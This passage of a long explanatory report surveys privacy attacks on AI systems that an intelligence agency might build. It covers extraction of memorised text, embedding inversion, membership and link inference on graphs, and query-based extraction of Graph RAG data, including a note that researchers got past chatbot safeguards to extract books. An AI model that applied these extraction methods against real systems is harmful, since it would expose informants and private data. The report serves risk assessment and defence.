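A language model's probability of producing a passage is the product of its probabilities for each token, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) note that a model giving each of 50 tokens a probability of 90% would produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. They count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. For a 50-token passage, this requires a geometric average of 87% per token.

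The two tests can disagree. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, which Meta used in training its Llama 1 models. Greedy decoding from the 13-billion-parameter version produced text that differed slightly from the book, so it failed the test. But the exact passage had a probability of 0.1431 and would appear about once in every seven attempts. Small errors, such as a misplaced dash, would hardly matter to a spy, and if versions within five token edits also count, the probability rises to at least 0.716.

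A good model can also predict text it has never seen, which makes a short match weak evidence of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this using OLMo 2, whose training data are public. They tested it on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training and 5,000 from afterwards. When they asked for only ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

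This matters for intelligence because many secrets are short. A name may take only two or three tokens. If a model completes a sentence about Larkmoor with "Vey", an outsider cannot easily tell whether it memorised a report or guessed the name of a well-known businessman, and might believe a wrong guess.

The same research found that a model memorises far more text than an attacker could extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a more recent novel by the same author as a baseline. An attacker making up to 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. The chance of generating some memorised passages was close to 10⁻²¹ per attempt, so an attacker making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95% sure of seeing such a passage.

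An attacker who has captured the parameters can calculate the probability of a passage they suspect was in the training data, without waiting for the model to generate it. This only confirms text that the attacker already has, but a hostile service may have written the text itself. It could give a document to someone it suspects of being a double agent. If the agency's model later assigns that document an unusually high probability, the service has evidence that the agency received it.

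### What larger models give back

Larger language models memorise more text. In Cooper and colleagues' study of near-verbatim extraction, the number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to 535 with 13 billion and 4,324 with 70 billion. Memorisation also varies greatly from book to book. In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable parameters and found that most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely, and the team recovered a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from a prompt containing just its first few words.

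Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, with mixed results. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-verbatim blocks with at least 100 matching words. Their best attempts recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, having reproduced 4.0% of the book. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the team circumvented their safeguards, which was unnecessary for the other two. Most attempts on other books yielded 10% or less. The experiments date from August and September 2025, and all four models now have successors.

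These results show that a large model can store a long text, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is to store a secret report that it saw once. People have copied and quoted *Harry Potter* all over the web, so a model has probably seen passages from it many times.

### Fine-tuning on repeated details

The closest evidence comes from Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four small models, with one or two billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary tasks and records containing personal details. They inserted 800 email addresses and telephone numbers into this data, each between one and 50 times. The attacker could query the finished model and knew the text immediately before each secret, but could not see the parameters.

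Gemma-2-2B leaked 46.9% of the details that appeared five times and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. Llama-3.2-1B leaked 16.4% at five appearances, 64.4% at ten and 94.7% at twenty. Gemma-3-1B leaked almost nothing up to ten appearances but 61.7% at fifty. To check that the number of copies was responsible, Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. It leaked none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 98% after fifty.

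The fourth model, VaultGemma, was pretrained with differential privacy, but that did not protect data from later training. After ordinary fine-tuning, it leaked 45.8% of the details that appeared fifty times. Applying differential privacy during fine-tuning prevented every extraction in the test but reduced accuracy somewhat.

In an intelligence archive, important details tend to recur. The telephone number of a man the agency has watched for years appears in dozens of reports, and an informant's codename may head every report from that informant. Fine-tuning is most likely to store these repeated strings. Deleting identical reports would help only partly, because *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that approximate copies also cause memorisation. An allied service's summary of the dock worker's report could count as an approximate copy.

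The agency would struggle to predict which secrets will leak. Noor and colleagues used a membership-inference score to predict which training secrets an attacker could extract, and it did hardly better than chance, although in a related test it separated training records from unseen ones very well. Testing extraction directly is more informative, but the results still depend on how the tester queries the model. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* also cites work in which how much text a model memorised verbatim did not necessarily predict what a person could extract with ordinary questions.

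It is unclear how well results from small models apply to the larger ones that an agency would probably use. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that larger models revealed more personal data even before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did not consistently increase leakage in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Leakage also differed significantly among the seven languages tested, so measuring leakage from an agency's English reports may be a poor way to estimate leakage from its Arabic or Russian ones.

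Fine-tuning can also cause models to reproduce text from earlier training. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The longest passage the models reproduced verbatim exceeded 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of the test books. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led to the reproduction of text from books by more than 30 other authors.

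Liu and colleagues also report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, but that figure is unreliable. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that it counts matches of only five words, combines them across 100 attempts per excerpt, and relies on prompts that may give away some of the wording. Cooper still accepts the long passages as genuine extraction and considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text. An agency that trains a model on secret reports and lets each department fine-tune its own copy should therefore expect the copies to contain those secrets, even if the original model did not output them when prompted.

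### From a vector back to a sentence

To build a vector index, a program splits the reports into passages, and an embedding model, or encoder, turns each passage into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search for smuggling by sea can find the dock worker's report even if it never uses the word "smuggling". These lists represent text, whereas the embeddings of a knowledge graph represent entities and relations.

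Repetition matters much less for embeddings than for language models. A fine-tuned model may retain nothing of a report that appeared once in its training data, but an index has a separate vector for every passage, and the vector is useful only if it preserves much of the meaning. Many indexes also store the passages in plain text, which a thief can read without inverting the vectors. Inversion becomes important when the agency guards the text more closely than the vectors, or shares the vectors with a partner because it believes they are unreadable.

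The best-known method comes from John Morris and colleagues, who described it in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their attacker can run the encoder that produced the stolen vector. The attacker first embeds a large amount of ordinary text and trains a model to go from vectors back to text. Its first guess is usually about the right subject but has many of the words wrong. The attacker then improves it in a loop:

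1. Embed the guess with the same encoder.
2. Compare the result with the stolen vector.
3. Give a second trained model the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and let it write a better guess.
4. Repeat, keeping the guesses whose vectors come closest.

For the dock worker's report, the first guess might be "a sailor says the ship was unloaded in the evening by a businessman". Its vector would be close to the stolen one but not identical, and the attacker could use the difference to infer what might be missing. After a few rounds, the guess might mention night, a captain and the name Vey. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

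Inversion is harder but still possible when the attacker doesn't know the encoder. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one encoder's space into another's without any texts embedded by both. The method relies on different encoders arranging meanings in similar patterns. It learns to map both sets of vectors into a shared space and back, so that translated vectors are hard to tell from real ones and keep their distances from one another. An attacker who has only a large collection of stolen vectors can therefore translate them into the space of an available encoder and attempt inversion there. The reconstructions are rougher than Morris's, but they contained some of the names and dates in a collection of company emails.

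### Identifying people from DNA embeddings

Partial recovery of prose is hard to score, because a paraphrase can be as damaging as an exact copy. DNA has only four letters, so a program can count the errors in a recovered sequence. Some institutions are considering sharing DNA embeddings instead of sequences. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026) tests whether this protects the people whose DNA is embedded.

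Kreuer and colleagues used three models that produce a vector for each small piece of a DNA sequence, and averaged these vectors into one. Averaging removes the explicit order of the pieces, but each vector also reflects the neighbouring pieces, so some information about the order survives. The attacker trained a fairly small decoder on sequences from the public human reference genome and their embeddings. They then tried to identify people among 1,000 candidates whose DNA was on file. They reconstructed snippets of 25 letters from places where people often differ, compared them with each candidate's DNA and added up the similarities.

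| Embedding model | Similarity at 25 letters | Similarity at 100 letters | Places needed for 99% identification, positions known | The same, positions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 0.997 | 0.665 | 32 | 64 |
| NTv2 | 0.979 | 0.675 | 32 | 128 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.528 | 0.508 | 256 | not reached |

A similarity of 1 means a perfect copy, and random letters score between 0.34 and 0.44. For Evo 2, the decoder got 96% of the 25-letter snippets exactly right but fewer than 2% of the 100-letter ones, since a vector of fixed size has to represent more as the sequence grows. Randomly chosen positions, where most people have the same letters, revealed less. Even when the attacker knew the positions, they needed 512 of them for Evo 2 and NTv2.

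The DNABERT-2 result is the most instructive for an intelligence service. The attacker reconstructed almost none of the snippets exactly, but slight resemblances at 256 known positions were enough to identify the right person 99% of the time. Identification failed when the attacker did not know where the snippets belonged.

These numbers do not apply to prose, but weak clues add up there too. An index may contain hundreds of passages from one informant. From twenty vague reconstructions, a hostile service might infer that the informant works nights, handles customs papers and has recently been ill. If it had a list of everyone employed at Port Osk, it could compare each person with those clues. Reports about routine weather would not help identify the informant, just as the places where everyone's DNA is the same do not help identify a person.

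Kreuer and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a method that requires no reconstruction. An attacker with the same encoder could embed each candidate sequence and see which result is closest to the stolen vector. With an index of reports, the attacker could embed sentences that name different owners of Larkmoor and compare each with the stored vectors. An attacker could check a suspicion this way with little computation, though differences in wording might easily hide a difference of one name.

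### Reading reports only when asked

If a model only reads reports in its prompt, an attacker cannot recover them by extracting text from its parameters or by fine-tuning a stolen copy. An agency can also withdraw a report from such a system by deleting it from the store and the index, but it cannot simply delete a report from a fine-tuned model.

*TRAP* (2026) separates what a model remembers from what it reads in the prompt, which are easy to confuse when testing a system. It fine-tunes models on invented job applicants' dossiers, then asks for an applicant's email, telephone number and address with the dossier removed from the prompt, so a model can fill in the details only from memory.

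The system's answers remain a risk. A user may get the system to retrieve a report and repeat or summarise it, and an attacker who does this often enough may rebuild part of a graph connected to the model through Graph RAG. Prompts and answers also leave records. If the agency later fine-tunes a model on its analysts' conversations, any reports pasted into them become training data.

### Names, places and source identifiers

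Fine-tuned models can return exact strings from their training reports, so a telephone number or a source's codename is at risk if it recurs in them. The place of a single meeting is safer unless other reports repeat it. An attacker would also need some idea of the surrounding text. Noor and colleagues gave their attacker all the text up to the missing detail. An outsider would rarely have that, but a former analyst who knows the agency's standard report form might have part of it.

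Inverting an embedding recovers a passage's meaning more reliably than its exact wording. Morris and colleagues tested their method on hospital notes and recovered most of the patients' full names, but only a minority of the notes word for word. Places central to a passage should also have a good chance of being recovered, because a useful index has to distinguish Port Osk from other harbours. An arbitrary source number is probably harder to recover because it adds almost nothing to the passage's meaning, and a single wrong digit makes it useless or identifies someone else. A wrong name can be worse than a missing one, since the decoder may replace an unusual name with a common one and produce a fluent sentence about an innocent person.

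Removing codenames before embedding the reports therefore only partly protects informants. A rough reconstruction showing that Vey is behind Larkmoor would not name the dock worker, but Vey could still work out who had talked because so few people know of the arrangement.

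## Inferring hidden relationships from a graph's embeddings or structure

A knowledge graph embedding can show whether the graph links Vey with Larkmoor, which may be all Vey wants to know. Nobody can recover the dock worker's report from the embedding, because it contains no sentences.

### Why stored triples score better

TransE, the method in the earlier example, tries to make h + r ≈ t for every stored triple. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same graph would produce different coordinates. Suppose this run puts Vey at (1, 0), the relation "controls" at (0, 1) and Larkmoor at (1, 1.1). Vey plus "controls" is (1, 1), which is 0.1 from Larkmoor. A bakery at (2, 2) is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 from that point, so a triple in which Vey controls the bakery scores much worse.

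The gap comes from training, which compares each stored triple with a false copy, such as the one with the bakery, and calculates a loss:

loss = max(0, γ + d(stored) − d(false))

Here d is the distance by which a triple misses, and the margin γ is how much smaller that distance should be for the stored triple than for the false one. With a margin of 1, if Larkmoor was still at (1, 1.8) early in training, the loss was 1 + 0.8 − 1.41 = 0.39, and the program moved the vectors to reduce it. With Larkmoor at (1, 1.1), the sum is negative, so the loss is zero and this comparison no longer changes the vectors.

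Suppose Vey also controls a warehouse firm and the agency doesn't know. No stored triple pulls the firm toward (1, 1), but the addresses and customers it shares with Vey's other businesses bring it to (1.6, 1.5), a distance of 0.78. Link prediction works because this distance is smaller than the bakery's 1.41. Membership inference uses Larkmoor's even smaller distance, 0.1, as a sign that the graph contains the triple.

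This difference is less clear for some relations. If Vey controls ten companies, training TransE pushes all ten towards (1, 1), and an unrecorded company may end up among them. Hayder (2026) notes in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that TransE works well for one-to-one relations but poorly when one head has many tails.

### Testing a triple against the scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Knowledge Graphs*, tested whether an outsider could exploit the difference. They attacked four embedding methods: TransE, the related TransH, and DistMult and ComplEx, which multiply vectors where TransE adds them. The attacker submits a triple and sees only the model's output.

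The transfer attack needs a shadow graph, one that resembles the target graph. The attacker trains an embedding on half of the shadow graph, records the scores for both halves, and trains a small neural network to tell the two sets of scores apart. The attacker then uses that network to classify the target model's scores. The loss-based attack needs no shadow graph. The attacker collects scores for many candidate triples, converts them to losses, and assumes that triples with a below-average loss were in the training data. In the correctness-based attack, the attacker sees only whether the model classifies a triple as true or false, and assumes that correctly classified triples were in the training data.

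The table gives the accuracy of each attack, averaged over the four embedding methods. Half of the test triples came from the training data, so guessing would score 50%.

| Graph | Contents | Transfer | Loss-based | Correctness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | Word meanings | 93.02% | 91.35% | 80.62% |
| FB15k-237 | General facts | 81.91% | 76.76% | 58.62% |
| NELL-995 | Facts from the web | 85.42% | 80.62% | 65.20% |
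| DDB14 | Diseases and drugs | 97.49% | 94.18% | 64.90% |
| FinKG | Stocks and stockholders | 95.22% | 92.50% | 61.22% |

The other half of the test triples came from the same graphs and were just as true, but the models had not trained on them. The attacks therefore had to detect more than plausibility, and a good model revealing only general facts doesn't explain these results. FinKG, which records who holds shares in which companies, is the closest to Vey's case. The transfer attack on TransE was 99.99% accurate on FinKG, although the shadow graph covered the Shenzhen stock exchange and the target covered Shanghai.

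Wang and colleagues link the differences between graphs to overfitting, which they measure as a model's accuracy on its training triples minus its accuracy on other triples. FB15k-237 and NELL-995 are the largest of the five graphs and the hardest to overfit. An agency's graph of a single smuggling network could be far smaller and therefore more exposed.

An attacker who saw only the model's true-or-false answers identified nearly every training triple, but also flagged many triples outside the training data because the model had correctly classified them as true. The attack worked best on models that were bad at classifying new facts as true.

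An attack can work even if the shadow graph is a poor match for the target graph. In tests on ComplEx, accuracy stayed above 74% when the shadow graph covered an unrelated subject. Using the wrong kind of model to imitate the target reduced accuracy more. An attacker who used DistMult to imitate TransH did no better than chance, because the two methods give training triples scores with opposite signs.

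### Training an embedding with partners

Allied services may want a better embedding without showing each other their graphs. In federated embedding, each partner trains on its own graph and sends only its entity vectors to a server, keeping its relation vectors to itself. The server averages the vectors of entities that appear in several partners' graphs and sends the averages back. The partners and server repeat this process for many rounds.

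Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* that the exchanged vectors still reveal triples. A dishonest server sees all of a partner's entity vectors. In TransE, subtracting the head's vector from the tail's should give roughly the vector of the relation between them, so the server does this for every pair of entities. Vey and Larkmoor give (0, 1.1), and other pairs of owners and companies should also give vectors near (0, 1). Unrelated pairs give scattered results, so the server looks for dense clusters, and a pair in one probably has a relation. To identify the relation, the server consults another graph on the same subject, which might show that people often control companies.

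A curious partner sees only the averages, but it knows what it sent. With two partners, it can double the average and subtract its own vector to get the other's exactly. If the average for Larkmoor is (1, 1.1) and the attacker sent (0.8, 1.4), the victim sent (1.2, 0.8). With N partners, the same method gives the average of all the others:

others' average = (N × average − own) / (N − 1)

The attacker then scores the suspected triple using these entity vectors and its own relation vector, and compares the result with the score from its own entity vectors.

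A partner willing to break the rules can also test whether the victim holds the triple linking Vey to Larkmoor. It reverses Larkmoor's vector before sending it, so that the triple scores badly. If the victim holds the triple, its training will pull the vector back toward the correct position over the next few rounds, and the score will recover. Embedding poisoning can also send false numbers into a shared model, but this attack does so to learn a secret.

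Hu and colleagues tested each attack on 1,000 triples, half of which the victim had trained on. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged triples that the victim had trained on) and recall (the share of the victim's training triples that the attack flagged). The server's attack scored 0.75 to 0.90, the curious partner's 0.72 to 0.87 and the rule-breaking partner's 0.73 to 0.88. Flagging every triple would score 0.67, so the lowest scores represent only a small leak. The scores also come from each attack's best round of training, which a real attacker might not be able to identify.

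The server's attack worked only on TransE and RotatE, which treats a relation as a rotation. The partners could test only entities that appeared in both graphs. Collusion removes some of these limits. The server can give a partner the victim's complete entity vectors, and the partner's knowledge of relations means the server doesn't need another graph.

Hu and colleagues also tested DP-FLames, a defence based on differential privacy. It limits how far any one triple can move the vectors and adds random noise. The standard method adds noise to every entity's vector at every step, although a step may involve very few of them. In one TransE model, only 1% of the values were active. DP-FLames selects the active entities, using noise to keep the selection private, and changes only their vectors. An adaptive version starts with heavy noise and reduces it during training, because the rule-breaking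 partner's attack works best in the early rounds.

The defence reduced the attacks' average success rate from 83.1% to 59.4%. Without it, TransE ranked the correct answer in its top ten 57% of the time on FB15k-237. The adaptive defence lowered this to 51%, and the standard method to 25%. The adaptive defence reduced accuracy much more for RotatE on NELL-995, where the share of correct first answers fell from 68% to 34%.

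These accuracy figures are for a privacy budget (ε) of 16, where a smaller number means stronger protection. The mathematical guarantee means little in practice at this level because it allows some outcomes to be e¹⁶, or almost nine million, times as likely with a triple as without it. The evidence for the defence is therefore its performance against these three attacks, and a better attack might defeat it.

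### Restoring links that the owner removed

An owner can also try to protect a relation by refusing to answer questions about it. Hayder tested this with film recommendations. The attacker could not ask for a user's gender, but guessed it from five films the system recommended to that user. On data from Yahoo Movies, the guess was right for 70% of users, compared with 52% when the films were random. Replacing two of the five recommendations with random films lowered the success rate only to 67%. Replacing four lowered it to 61%, but cut recommendation quality by more than half.

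An agency would face the same problem if it let a partner ask which ports a company's ships might visit but not who controls the company. But Hayder's attack relies on general patterns in what men and women watch, so it can suggest that a fact is true without showing that anyone has recorded it.

*Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs* (Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues, 2026) tests whether links deleted before a graph is shared can be restored from the rest of the graph. The researchers deleted links of one type from FB15k-237, and the attacker saw anonymous identifiers instead of names. For each pair of entities, a classifier received five numbers: how many links each entity had, how often each took part in particular relations, and how much their neighbourhoods overlapped. The overlap is the number of neighbours they share divided by the number that either entity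 has. If Vey's neighbours are a bank, a lawyer and a port, and Larkmoor's are the same lawyer and port and a ship, they share two of four neighbours and the overlap is 0.5.

The first test covered 283,831 pairs, about 3% of which had the hidden relation, a film's genre. The better of two classifiers reached an average precision of 0.949, where 1 would mean that every real link ranked above every other pair. Random ranking scored 0.030. But the classifier was trained on a large sample of correct answers from the original graph, and few real attackers would have such a sample. It also scored only pairs that already appeared together in a visible triple. Vey and Larkmoor have no public link, so this attack would never score them as a pair.

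In a more realistic test, the attacker knew the hidden relation for about 70% of the heads and had to infer the rest. Bouguerra and colleagues used TransE to find visible relations similar to the hidden one, then listed likely tails and ranked them for each remaining head. The top guess was a correct genre for 74% of 563 films, and it was right in 46% of 112 cases for award nominees. For a rare relation with 122 triples in the whole graph, it was wrong in all three cases they could test.

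Success also depended on how popular the tail (here, the genre) was. The top guess was right for 92% of films in the quarter with the most popular genres and for 43% in the quarter with the least popular. Part of this success may come from guessing common genres rather than from the graph's structure, since "drama" is a good guess for almost any film. Bouguerra and colleagues compare their results only with random ranking, which doesn't control for popularity.

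On this evidence, deleting the link between a person and a large ministry would do little to hide that they work there if the graph still links thousands of others to it. A deleted link showing who controls a shell company looks harder to recover, because the company has few links and probably only one owner. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one dataset and a handful of rare links.

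### Links that influence a neural network

A graph neural network classifies nodes, for instance as ordinary companies or likely fronts. At each layer, it combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so links affect the predictions even though the model never scores a triple. Attacks on these models mostly ignore the type of relation and infer only whether two nodes are linked.

Linked nodes in a graph neural network share information, so they tend to receive similar predictions. In *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, He, Jia and colleagues (2020) used this similarity to guess which nodes were linked. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a linked pair ranks above an unlinked one, so random guessing gives 0.5. An attacker who saw only the predictions reached 0.959 on Citeseer, a network of research papers that cite one another, but 0.635 on the chemical dataset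 ENZYMES. Knowing some of the real links raised the ENZYMES figure to 0.882, and across the eight datasets this knowledge helped more than knowing the nodes' attributes or having a similar graph. An adversary who has assembled the public part of an intelligence graph would already have some real links to use in this way.

Two unlinked nodes can also receive similar predictions. *LinkTeller* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) instead infers links from influence. The attacker slightly changes one node's features and checks which other nodes' predictions change. If a small change to Vey's record alters the prediction for Larkmoor, information is probably passing along an edge. The attacker ranks all pairs by the size of this effect and flags the top pairs as links, up to the estimated number of links in the graph. *GRID* (2025), which proposes a defence, treats similarity and influence as the two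 main ways to steal links.

LinkTeller is designed for a setting where one department holds the facts about each entity and another holds the links. An agency that keeps its sources' contacts in a separate office could plausibly fit this description. Wu and colleagues found that training with differential privacy did not always stop the attack when ε was above 5, which is another reason to be wary of a privacy budget of 16.

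*Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a white-box attack that infers links with an AUC of about 0.87 on Cora, another citation network. A version that could only query the model reached 0.845 but needed 10,000 queries. The white-box attack's AUC was almost 1 for the 5% of edges with the most influence on the model's predictions. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) covers models that can classify nodes they did not train on, and found that these leak links even when the attacker submits each node without any neighbours.

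An attacker can also reconstruct the whole graph at once. In *Beyond Homophily*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) start with a guess at the edges, run the guessed graph through the model and compare each layer's outputs with those from the real graph. They then adjust the edges to make the outputs match, much as the face attacks adjust pixels. Combining several kinds of leaked information with equal weight often helped little and sometimes made the reconstruction worse. The nodes' categories were unreliable for inferring links where links mostly join nodes of different categories, as they do in much of an intelligence graph, where people control companies and companies own ships.

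### How many of the flagged links are real

He et al. tested equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, and about half of the triples in the membership tests came from the training data. In a real graph, nearly all possible links are missing. A graph with 1,000 entities has 999,000 ordered pairs of distinct entities. Suppose that 5,000 of these pairs are linked, and that an attack detects 90% of the real links and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs.

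| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Not linked | 994,000 | 9,940 |
| Total | 999,000 | 14,440 |

Only 4,500 of the 14,440 flagged links, or about 31%, are real. In a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, about 99% of the links flagged by the same attack would be real. To reach even 90% precision on the full graph, the attack would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%. Precision can be low even when AUC is high. In the first test by Bouguerra and colleagues, the weaker classifier had an AUC of 0.958 but an average precision of only 0.438.

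A list can still be useful when only 31% of the pairs on it are real links. This one covers about 1.4% of all the pairs but contains nine-tenths of the real links. A hostile service could check the list against phone records or look only at the highest-scoring pairs. A service willing to arrest innocent people might act on the list without checking it.

A positive result is much more reliable when the adversary already suspects a specific link. If Vey thinks there is a 50% chance that the agency has linked him with Larkmoor, a positive result from this attack raises it to 99%, and a negative one lowers it to 9%. If he starts at 10%, a positive result raises it to 91%. In both cases, a positive result multiplies the odds by 90, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The attack did badly on the whole graph because the odds that a random pair is linked start at about 1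 to 199.

But a false-alarm rate of 1% is probably too low here. Most unlinked pairs are as unlikely as Vey and the bakery, and any reasonable model will reject them. The hard cases are links that are true or plausible but absent from the graph, such as Vey's warehouse firm, and Wang and colleagues' tests used cases closer to these. Their transfer attack on TransE identified 88% of the training triples in FB15k-237, and its precision of 81% implies false alarms for about 21% of the rest. At those rates, a positive result would raise Vey's estimate from 50% to 81%, or from 10% to 32%. Querying the model again would not help, because it would return the same score. He would need independent evidence, such as an unexpected inspection of the *Sable Tern*.

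## Rebuilding a private graph by asking questions of it

An attack on an embedding lets Vey estimate how probable a fact is, but a Graph RAG system might give him the stored fact itself. He needs only an account and a series of questions to ask. For each question, the system passes part of the graph to a language model as text, and the model's answer can repeat more of that text than the question requires.

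### What the model receives

Suppose a harbour inspector with an account asks who owns the *Sable Tern*. The retrieval program converts the question into a vector, compares it with the vectors of the graph's entities and selects the closest ones, here the ship and Larkmoor. It then collects their relations and neighbours, so the model might receive these records:

| Head | Relation | Tail | Description |
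|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor Trading | owns | *Sable Tern* | Larkmoor is the ship's registered owner. |
| Anton Vey | controls | Larkmoor Trading | A dock worker at Port Osk reports that Vey is behind the company. |
| *Sable Tern* | called at | Port Osk | The ship unloaded at night. |

The inspector needs only the first record. From the second, Vey would learn that the agency has linked him to Larkmoor and who told the agency about the link. In Microsoft's GraphRAG and in LightRAG, a faster system of the same type, a language model writes such descriptions while building the graph.

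Plain document retrieval gives the model passages as people wrote them. One passage may mention "A. Vey" while another may refer to the owner of Larkmoor, and somebody still has to work out that they are the same man. A graph record already makes that connection. Its short, regular format also makes it easy for a model to repeat and for an attacker's program to collect.

The system discloses stored data in its answers, and the attacker recovers nothing from the model's parameters, so this is not model inversion. But the harm can be the same or greater, because Vey learns that the agency holds the triple whether he gets this from an embedding's scores or from an answer, and the answer may also name the source. He can't fully trust the answer, since language models sometimes invent relations.

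### How much of the graph leaks

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared plain and graph-based retrieval on 5,000 emails from the energy company Enron and 5,000 dialogues between doctors and patients. They sent 250 queries in each setting and measured the share of retrieved entities and relations that appeared in the system's answers. The table gives the results of queries aimed at particular people or details, as ranges across three language models.

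| Data | Retrieval | Entities leaked | Relations leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Plain | 7–10% | 3–6% |
| Emails | GraphRAG | 52–74% | 41–74% |
| Emails | LightRAG | 50–61% | 44–60% |
| Medical dialogues | Plain | 23–24% | 13–14% |
| Medical dialogues | GraphRAG | 40–69% | 34–72% |
| Medical dialogues | LightRAG | 26–41% | 28–34% |

These are shares of what the model received. The revealed share of the whole graph grew more slowly. On the medical data, targeted queries had revealed about 5% of GraphRAG's 12,283 entities after 50 queries and over 27% after 250.

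The difference was largest for contact details. GraphRAG leaked between 542 and 727 telephone numbers, email addresses and similar items from the Enron emails, while plain retrieval leaked only 46 to 53. The extraction program that built the graph had turned some telephone numbers into separate entities, each with a description saying whose number it was. On the medical data, where the attacker wanted passages about a named disease, both kinds of retrieval leaked roughly 200 items.

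Liu and colleagues conclude that Graph RAG leaks less of the original text than plain retrieval but more structure. Their figures support the claim about structure much better than the claim about text. Nearly all the text that GraphRAG repeated word for word came from descriptions written by a language model. In one test on the emails, only 109 of 5,906 repeated excerpts came from the emails themselves. But plain retrieval also repeated almost no original text, probably because the researchers designed their queries to extract lists of entities and relations. An agency should not assume that converting its reports into a graph will protect their wording.

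With more queries, an attacker can rebuild much of a small graph. In *GraphSteal*, Gu, Mao and colleagues (2026) started from one entity, asked about its neighbours, then about their neighbours, and so on. They report recovering over 90% of the original graph in tests on hospital records and on Freebase, a public collection of general facts. The share of entities recovered ranged from 89% to 96%, depending on the data, language model and retrieval system.

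Most of those graphs were small pieces of larger ones, often built around a single patient. Gu and colleagues sorted the hospital graphs by size and found that the attack recovered 92% of the entities in graphs of 100 to 500 entities but only 64% in those with more than 5,000. An entity with very many neighbours has more records than the model can process at once, so the model never receives some of them. Mistakes also accumulate, because each round of questions depends on the answers to the last.

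A second attack also did worse on a larger graph. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems*, used 1,000 queries on a medical graph with 1,415 entities and recovered 87% of its entities and 80% of its relations from GraphRAG. On a graph of 8,259 entities drawn from twenty novels, 2,000 queries recovered 61% of the entities and 53% of the relations. Even on the medical graph, 39% of the relations the attack reported were wrong. LightRAG leaked more on both graphs, and about 97% of the relations taken from it were correct.

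An intelligence graph may hold millions of entities, so copying one this way would take a conspicuous number of queries. But a hostile service may care about only a few of those entities. *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tries to recover every relation of a chosen entity. The researchers, from the South Korean university KAIST and the country's National Security Research Institute, instructed the language model not to disclose the retrieved records or the graph's structure. The attack still achieved an F1 score of up to 82.9 out of 100.

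As in the tests on shared embeddings, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the graph holds ten relations for Vey, and an attacker reports eight, of which six are real. Precision is 75% (six of eight), recall is 60% (six of ten) and F1 is about 67. In the South Korean study, a relation counted as real only if both entities and the relation type were right, so reporting that Vey "advises" Larkmoor would not have counted. A score of 82.9 therefore means the attacker's list of an entity's direct relations was mostly correct and mostly complete. On a graph built from more than 50,000 emails, scores ranged from 52.7 to 70.0, depending on the language model.

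### Instructions and summaries

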